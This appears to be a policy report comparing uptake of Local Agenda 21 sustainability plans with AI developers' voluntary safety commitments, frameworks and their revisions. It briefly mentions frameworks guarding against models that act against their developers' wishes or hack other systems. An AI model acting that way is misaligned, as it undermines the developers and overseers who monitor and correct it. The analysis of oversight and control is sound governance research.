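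The researchers also held 13 interviews and three group discussions in 2016 and 2017, mostly with mayors, officials and staff of the agencies that promoted the programmes. Interviewees said municipalities had so far carried out only the "easier" projects. A council might build a cycle path, for example, but leave the roads for cars unchanged. Measures that changed how people travelled would have cost more and caused more conflict, and local politicians wanted results that voters could see before the next election.

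Grants often paid for writing a strategy but not for carrying it out, much like the consultants' contracts in Portugal. The work also depended on a few people in each place, and some municipalities dropped it when those people left. This is a particular danger in small Austrian municipalities, where only about three in ten mayors work full time in the role. Interviewees said some members of one energy programme barely knew they belonged to it.

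These people ran or promoted the programmes, so they had little reason to belittle what they had achieved, but many wanted more money and support from higher government, which gave them a reason to stress what was missing. The finding covers all four programmes, so it may describe Local Agenda 21 less well than the energy schemes. It still fits the Portuguese evidence that councils did the cheap and uncontroversial parts and stopped when the work became harder.

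Every Swedish municipality had joined Local Agenda 21 by 1996, but Echebarria and colleagues report substantial doubt about whether many of them had begun to work in a new way or had relabelled what they were already doing. Universal participation makes relabelling more likely, because it must include municipalities with little interest in the programme.

Some evidence is more favourable. Research on four small and medium-sized Swedish municipalities, cited in the Spanish waste study, concluded that Local Agenda 21 had significantly strengthened how they managed natural resources. Relabelling may therefore have been common but not universal.

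Activity later declined in Sweden too. *Project or Process?* (Eckerberg and Dahlgren, 2007) describes "a certain fatigue and less activity" after almost fifteen years, even though the central government had increased its financial support. Funding may be necessary in places with few resources of their own, such as Berlin's boroughs, but it did not keep Swedish councils interested.

### Absorbed or abandoned?

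When Eckerberg and Dahlgren surveyed Swedish municipalities, some said they had made Local Agenda 21 part of their regular work, and others said they had abandoned it. The first answer suggests a more hopeful reading of the decline, because a council that already consults its residents and considers the environment in every decision no longer needs a separate programme. ICLEI took this view in 2012, arguing that the name was disappearing because local sustainability had become an established field of policy and councils preferred their own words to United Nations jargon.

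ICLEI had an interest in the programme's success, but the programme did succeed in some places. The councils of Ferrara and Fano in Italy and Hanover in Germany made the work part of their routine. Botkyrka in Sweden turned it into a system of internal targets and certified its own departments against them. South Korean councils kept the original name, and by 2012 about 86% of the country's local governments had a Local Agenda 21 council. In Bergen, Norway, however, the programme ended in disenchantment.

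When a council says that sustainability is now part of everything it does, the claim is hard for outsiders to check, because there may be no separate office, budget or report left to inspect. The claim is more convincing when something specific has survived, as in Botkyrka, than when the council can point only to the word "sustainable" in its other plans.

There is clearer evidence about which municipalities joined later schemes. The largest in Europe was the Covenant of Mayors, which the European Commission launched in 2008 to support local authorities' sustainable energy policies (Schneider, 2018, *Beyond Local Agenda 21*). By 2012 it had more than 3,000 signatories. Pinto and colleagues found that 25% of the Portuguese municipalities with a Local Agenda 21 later joined the covenant, compared with 14% of the rest. The gap was similar for participatory budgets (15% against 8%), in which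 residents help decide how a council spends part of its money.

Local Agenda 21 may have given these councils useful experience. But councils with capable staff or an ambitious mayor were more likely to join each new scheme anyway, and the comparison does not control for these factors or for the size of the municipality. Pinto and colleagues therefore present the link cautiously.

The covenant can also explain only part of what happened. If 22% of the Portuguese plans were still active and 25% of the municipalities had joined the covenant, then more than half had neither an active plan nor covenant membership, even if the two groups did not overlap. The covenant was also narrower than Local Agenda 21. It dealt with energy, so a council could join it and drop the social and economic parts of its plan. The participatory budgets kept residents involved but did not have to concern sustainability.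 Together, the two schemes preserved much of the original idea, but often in different towns.

### When the law required a strategy

In the United Kingdom, Local Agenda 21 was succeeded by the community strategy, which the Local Government Act 2000 required councils to write. The strategy was meant to improve the economic, social and environmental well-being of the area, and councils had to consult local people and organisations about it. Formally, this kept most of what Chapter 28 had asked for. Responsibility often moved from the environment department to the council's leadership, which should have given the work more weight.

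Many councils, however, were still finishing their Local Agenda 21 strategy when Parliament told them to write another long-term plan. According to ICLEI, British central government habitually introduced new programmes and labels as its priorities changed. A plan meant to guide a town for decades is of little use if the council has to replace it within a few years.

Some councils had little to lose when strategies became compulsory. Pinto and colleagues cite a 1996 British survey in which more than 90% of councils considered Local Agenda 21 worthwhile but only about a third had firmly committed to it. A compulsory strategy may have been the first serious one for the rest.

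Denmark made Local Agenda 21 itself compulsory. Miljøministeriet's *Lokal Agenda 21* (2004), a report by the environment ministry, traces the duty to a parliamentary resolution of November 1997. A law of February 2000 then obliged every municipality and county to publish a strategy every four years, starting by the end of 2003. Each strategy had to set political goals in five areas:

- reducing pressure on the environment
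- sustainable urban development
- biodiversity
- involving residents and businesses
- linking decisions across fields such as transport, health and the economy

The law did not specify how ambitious the goals should be or whether they should be measurable. The ministry stressed that the work was still based on a voluntary principle, because councils decided the content themselves.

The duty brought in councils that had stayed out. CASA's *Undersøgelse af det lokale Agenda 21-arbejde* (2004), a consultancy's review for the ministry, covers the 220 strategies submitted by July 2004, which came from 77% of municipalities and counties. Of the 73 municipalities that had not been active in 2001, 47 had submitted a strategy. But 38 authorities that had been active under the voluntary system had missed the deadline. The ministry and the municipalities' association wrote to the late authorities, and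 by December 84% had submitted.

Many of the strategies were short and lacked detail. CASA found that 94% contained goals, but only 27% had specific, measurable ones, such as cutting traffic noise on a named road by ten decibels within five years. More than a third were one or two pages long, and only 40% mentioned money or staff time for the work. Most did describe projects, often energy saving or green purchasing in the council's own buildings. These may have been worthwhile, but they required little from people outside the council.

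Two later reviews covered the duty once it had become routine. Arnborg and Andresen's *undersøgelse af kommuners og regioners Lokal Agenda 21-strategier* (2009) examined the second round for the environment ministry, after mergers had reduced the number of municipalities to 98. Naturstyrelsen, the Danish nature agency, published the third review, *Lokal Agenda 21 i kommunerne og regionerne*, in 2014.

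| Year of review | Strategies reviewed | Covered all five areas | Covered none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 220 of 284, including 10 from counties | 73% | 12% |
| 2009 | 94 of 98 | 74% | 11% |
| 2014 | 88 of 98 | 63% | 2% |

Arnborg and Andresen counted 94 strategies in the second round, a compliance rate of 96%, but 11 of them never mentioned sustainability or Local Agenda 21. They included those 11 because most councils now met the duty through their general planning strategy, and they treated any such document as a response. Without the 11, the rate falls to 85%. They also judged between 20 and 23 strategies to be unclear and non-committal.

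A change of method may partly explain the drop to 2% in the last column. When a council had not sent in a strategy, Naturstyrelsen looked for one in a national database, but counted it only if it was labelled as a Local Agenda 21 strategy. That rule would have excluded some of the emptiest documents from the previous round.

The fall in the share covering all five areas is harder to interpret. Naturstyrelsen observed that sustainability had become an integral part of ordinary municipal planning, so some councils may have dealt with the missing areas elsewhere. The share addressing the involvement of residents and businesses rose from 81% to 90%. But the share addressing biodiversity fell from 88% to 80%, although municipalities had taken on more responsibility for nature after the mergers.

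All three reviews judged councils by what they had written. CASA pointed out that this could be unfair to a council that had spent its time on projects and little on the document, and Arnborg and Andresen warned that other councils might not act on the goals they had set. The law got most councils to write a strategy and kept the subject on their agenda every four years, but the reviews could not establish whether it led them to do more. In 2023, twenty years after the first strategies were due, the Danish government proposed repealing the requirement.

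## Which AI developers have adopted safety commitments?

Since July 2023, AI developers have been able to join at least six voluntary safety schemes. A few American companies joined most of them. Most of China's large developers joined only one, which a Chinese industry body organised.

| Scheme | Date | Companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 |
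| Seoul Commitments | May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 |
| European Union code of practice | July 2025 | 26 in full and one in part, as of August 2025 |
| Joint Commitment | September 2026 | 6 |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | No list of signatories |

These totals are hard to compare because some lists include companies that do not build frontier models. The Seoul Commitments provide the best count of companies that did more than sign, since every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by a set date.

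### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced safety promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

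Several of the sixteen signatories, including Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sold business software and were not at the frontier of AI development, so the promises hardly applied to them. Elon Musk's company xAI never signed, although it launched in the same month as the commitments and went on to build some of the largest models. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul Commitments.

### What the Seoul signatories published

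Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, and 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed what all twenty had published. Twelve had a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

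IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, which is close to relabelling them, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on a user's device. METR leaves both companies out of the twelve.

| Headquarters | Seoul signatories | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
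| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the eleven American companies had published a framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. (Google DeepMind, based in London, counts as American here because Google owns it.) Without Inflection AI, the American figure would be nine out of ten. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and the company no longer competed at the frontier, so it had little for a framework to cover. The other countries had only one to three signatories each, so a single new framework would change a country's figure a great deal.

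Most of the frameworks appeared within a few months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled that year to at least twelve, which implies about five at the start of the year. METR (2025) already listed the same twelve companies in March, so nearly all the growth came in the first three months of 2025, around the summit in France that served as the deadline. No other signatory published a framework in the following nine months. Adoption seems to have levelled off, although nine months is a short time to judge by.

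The count also depends on what a document must contain to qualify. METR's comparison shows that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, which leaves nine companies. Amazon and xAI had thresholds but no condition for halting development. Excluding them leaves seven: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a framework must include both elements, 35% of the Seoul signatories had one, rather than 60%.

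Cohere's document differs most from the rest. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while most of the others deal with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The harms Cohere covers are serious, but the Seoul Commitments were about larger-scale risks.

The December 2025 list is the last count before California's law on frameworks took effect in January 2026. A framework that a large developer has published since then may reflect legal compliance rather than a voluntary commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. All five were already among METR's twelve, so they were revising frameworks they already had.

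A company may revise its framework often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework since February 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. Readers therefore need to know which version they are reading to know what a company has promised.

### The Chinese and European schemes

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with close ties to the government, announced that seventeen companies had signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, none of which had signed in Seoul. The companies promised to set up teams to manage safety risks, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. They did not promise to define an intolerable level of risk or to hold back a model that reached it.

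A count of Seoul signatories therefore understates how willing Chinese developers were to make commitments. Surveys of Local Agenda 21 similarly understated the work of American towns. But the Chinese text requires less than the Seoul text, so treating the two as equivalent would exaggerate what the seventeen companies agreed to.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework for frontier AI. It is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework. It shows that the idea had reached China, but it does not commit any companies there.

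The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in the same month. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. The code helps companies comply with a law that binds them whether or not they choose to sign.

In August 2025 the European Commission listed 26 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. No Chinese developer was on the list.

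Most of the 26 signatories were small companies that do not build frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of how many frontier developers took part. xAI signed only the chapter on severe risks and objected to the other two, so counting it as a refusal would miss its commitment to the part most relevant to safety.

Mistral AI signed the whole European code but had not published a framework under the Seoul Commitments. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code agree to write a framework and give it to EU regulators, but they do not have to publish it in full. A company that has not published a framework may therefore still have one.

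### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the Joint Commitment with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The White House also calls the document the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

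Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four "layers" that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
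2. An internal team. It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text is under 400 words long, and none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul Commitments, although it is more specific about who should check a company's work.

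Trump told reporters that a large group of AI leaders had signed the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports more than 30 people at the table but only six company signatures. Many of the guests probably did not run companies that train frontier models, so six out of 30 is not a fair adoption rate.

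The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the signatories matters more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch. Both companies develop their own models and had already published safety frameworks, so they were not opposed to voluntary commitments in general.

The signatories helped write the terms. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Companies are more likely to sign a text they have shaped, so the six signatures are weaker evidence of willingness than if a government had drafted the terms alone.

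The Joint Commitment also brought in no new developers, because all six had already signed the Seoul Commitments and published frameworks. Similarly, Portuguese councils with a Local Agenda 21 were more likely than others to join later schemes. Some of the promises may not be new either. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison already included some plan for oversight, so a company could present part of an existing arrangement as one of the four layers.

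Neither the text nor the White House set a penalty for breaking the promises. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, though he thought companies could not just ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement.

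By 31 December 2026 each company is due to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls

It is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

A company can meet all three December deadlines by appointing people and announcing a plan, which is little more than a council did in the first step of a Local Agenda 21. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their reports will go to a committee of the company's board, so the public may never see them.

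### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. After more talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, attributes them to Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others. The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, caution with frontier AI, human accountability, and a fair sharing of the benefits and burdens.

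The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), also names Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed, and states that the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. Faisal's headline, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026), calls the principles "rules" that the companies agreed to, but the article reports that there is no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

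A company that helps write a document has not adopted it unless it also formally decides to follow it. OpenAI came closest when George Osborne, who runs its work with governments, publicly welcomed the principles, but he did not say what OpenAI would do differently. Counting these companies as adopters would apply an even looser standard than ICLEI used in its second survey, when it at least looked for a commitment.

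### What share of developers is that?

The same few companies appear on list after list.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul | Chinese commitments | European code, August 2025 | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | All | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | All | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | All | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes |
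| xAI | No | Yes | No | Part | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | All | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | All | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | All | No |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | None | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | None | No |

Of these twelve companies, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four schemes outside China in full. All twelve signed at least one scheme, so a simple count of signatories would not show most of the differences between them.

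Counting signatures also leaves out developers that never signed. Alibaba, Apple, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot AI and Tencent build large general-purpose models but did not sign the Seoul Commitments. All except Apple are Chinese. Adding these eight to the twenty signatories gives a rough total for the industry, though not everyone would include the same developers.

| Group of developers | With a published framework, December 2025 | Share |
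|---|---|---|
| The original Seoul signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| All Seoul signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| All Seoul signatories and the eight that never signed | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The twenty signatories are the right group for judging whether companies kept their commitments, but the wider group of 28 is better for judging how far the practice has spread. None of the ten Chinese companies in that wider group had published a framework.

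The last row roughly weights developers by the capability of their models. Bengio and colleagues name these three as leading developers, and all of them have frameworks. Japan's Local Agenda 21 processes similarly covered few municipalities but most of the population. If severe risks come mainly from the most capable models, the 100% adoption rate among leading developers matters more than the 43% rate across the industry.

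But that share may not be reassuring for long. Bengio and colleagues also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that never signed the Seoul commitments make some of the strongest open-weight models. An ability that leads Anthropic or OpenAI to add safeguards could therefore be available within a year from a developer that has published no thresholds.

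## Do AI developers keep their commitments?

The White House commitments of 2023 are the oldest of the joint promises, so companies have had the most time to act on them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

### The White House scores

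The eight commitments were too vague for anyone to mark them simply as kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues turned their wording into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three:

- Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?
- Does it restrict access to staff who need it?

A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it did what the question described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

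OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten scored 53% or less. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
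| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The highest figure is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically got full marks. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

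Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The study gives an average of 23%, but that average includes full marks for Palantir, which the text lists among the eleven.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of such protection, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Some signatories also developed few models of their own. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security.

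All these scores measure disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, so a company may have done more than it disclosed. The scores may also overstate what a company did, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

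Some points were also easy to earn. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which helps them advertise, and all got a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that let a government institute examine their models directly.

Wang and colleagues' study cannot show how much the commitments changed what the companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, part of that group's higher score may reflect existing work relabelled as compliance. The researchers recommend that signatories publish a report within about six months, explaining in particular what they did that they would not otherwise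 have done.

### How firm are the safety frameworks?

A safety framework should be easier to assess, since the company writes its own rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published. The work came from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

The assessment used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if its provisions were exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

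Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Eight of the twelve companies had also signed the White House commitments, so their two scores can be compared.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
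| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two assessments' percentages measure different things, but they rank the companies in nearly the same order, which makes it less likely that either ranking is just a product of its scoring rules. This agreement doesn't show that the top companies are safer, because both assessments rely on documents, and a company with a large policy staff could do well on both.

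The framework scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an ambitious standard. They acknowledge that AI risk management is young, and some of the methods they look for may not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to what a model can do.

That only partly excuses the companies' low scores. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt arrangements that banks have used for decades. Seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing about internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

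All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" without defining them, which makes it doubtful whether they met the Seoul requirement for testable thresholds.

G42, an Emirati company that is not among the leading developers, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write its framework, which may have raised the score. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out, which could explain why such companies sometimes had the strongest provisions.

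These scores measure how strong a promise is on paper. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although its framework, then still a draft, promised to share such results. The final version, published in August, dropped specific thresholds from the draft, including the ones for cyberattacks, which Grok 4 had already exceeded.

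*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost rates each on the same six questions, using a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". One question is whether outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences.

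Rost considers voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design of the six. They carry no penalties, so they largely fail the test of consequences by definition. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses for others to test.

### How the promises change

Many Portuguese municipalities let their plans lapse without announcing it, whereas AI companies more often revise their policies. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to track because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of changes since 2023.

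| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research; replaced fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far from a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help with weapons to moderately resourced states; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
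| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; added risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Gave an oversight trust power to approve outside reviewers; narrowed the minimum circulation of unredacted risk reports to 200 employees |

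Some of Anthropic's changes tightened oversight or extended the framework to more risks, while others gave the company more discretion. Revision alone is not a sign of bad faith, because a company that never revised its framework would soon be testing for the wrong things.

Version 3.0 made a more fundamental change. Anthropic had promised to keep its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. One of them is security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights.

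Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic adds that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

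*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The new risk reports also cover more than the model cards that companies usually publish, because they assess overall risk. The safety goals are not binding, although Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public.

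The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Their objection is reasonable because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had become hard to keep.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul Commitments. Anthropic explained it at length, as the commitments require, but signatories also promised to hold back any model that remains too risky, with no exception for a company whose rivals don't hold back theirs.

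Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new wording:

- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating" from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as its example. The new version refers only to "historical rates".
- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would oversee decisions. It now refers to an "appropriate governance function".
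- xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. It now says only that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications.
- xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. It now says that it "may" do so.

Either company may have kept or improved its internal practice while simplifying the document. Outsiders cannot tell, because neither gave a clear reason for these changes.

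California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) followed in May 2026, explaining that its older framework also covers practices the law does not require. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary document may therefore still be easy to withdraw.

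### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's policy depended partly on what its competitors did even before 2026. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from version 2.2 under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the overall risk. Version 3.0 made this exception part of the policy's basic structure.

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out when Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead over all competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every close competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs.

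Anthropic commits to delay only when it has time to spare or when its rivals are being careful too. The commitment does not cover the case in which a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when competition is likely to create the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause of its own. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for the same kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, then meet three conditions:

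- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 80% would add little harm because attackers will use the rival's model anyway. The clause would not let OpenAI go below 60%, so the least careful company sets the minimum. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision about what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

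OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it. They also objected when OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's ability to influence people's beliefs, from the risks its framework tracks. OpenAI removed it because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

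AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the revised framework better organised than the old one and welcomes its attention to models that might act against their developer's wishes. But the framework does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so AI Lab Watch does not consider it much of a commitment.

Two other developers made their decisions depend on rivals' models. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it defend a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a model that merely matched a rival's dangerous ability might never cross it.

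Stelling and colleagues report concern among researchers that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry, since each company that lowers its safeguards changes the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer. Both arguments can be right, because one company's restraint may achieve little in a given month, but a rule that excuses every company from restraint makes restraint less likely across the industry.

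### OpenAI's framework in practice

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework. The framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

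On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold when the paper was written. Some work on Astra went ahead under new security rules, while much of the rest waited until it could meet them. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

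Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting its framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level under the existing framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework beforehand but had not done so in time.

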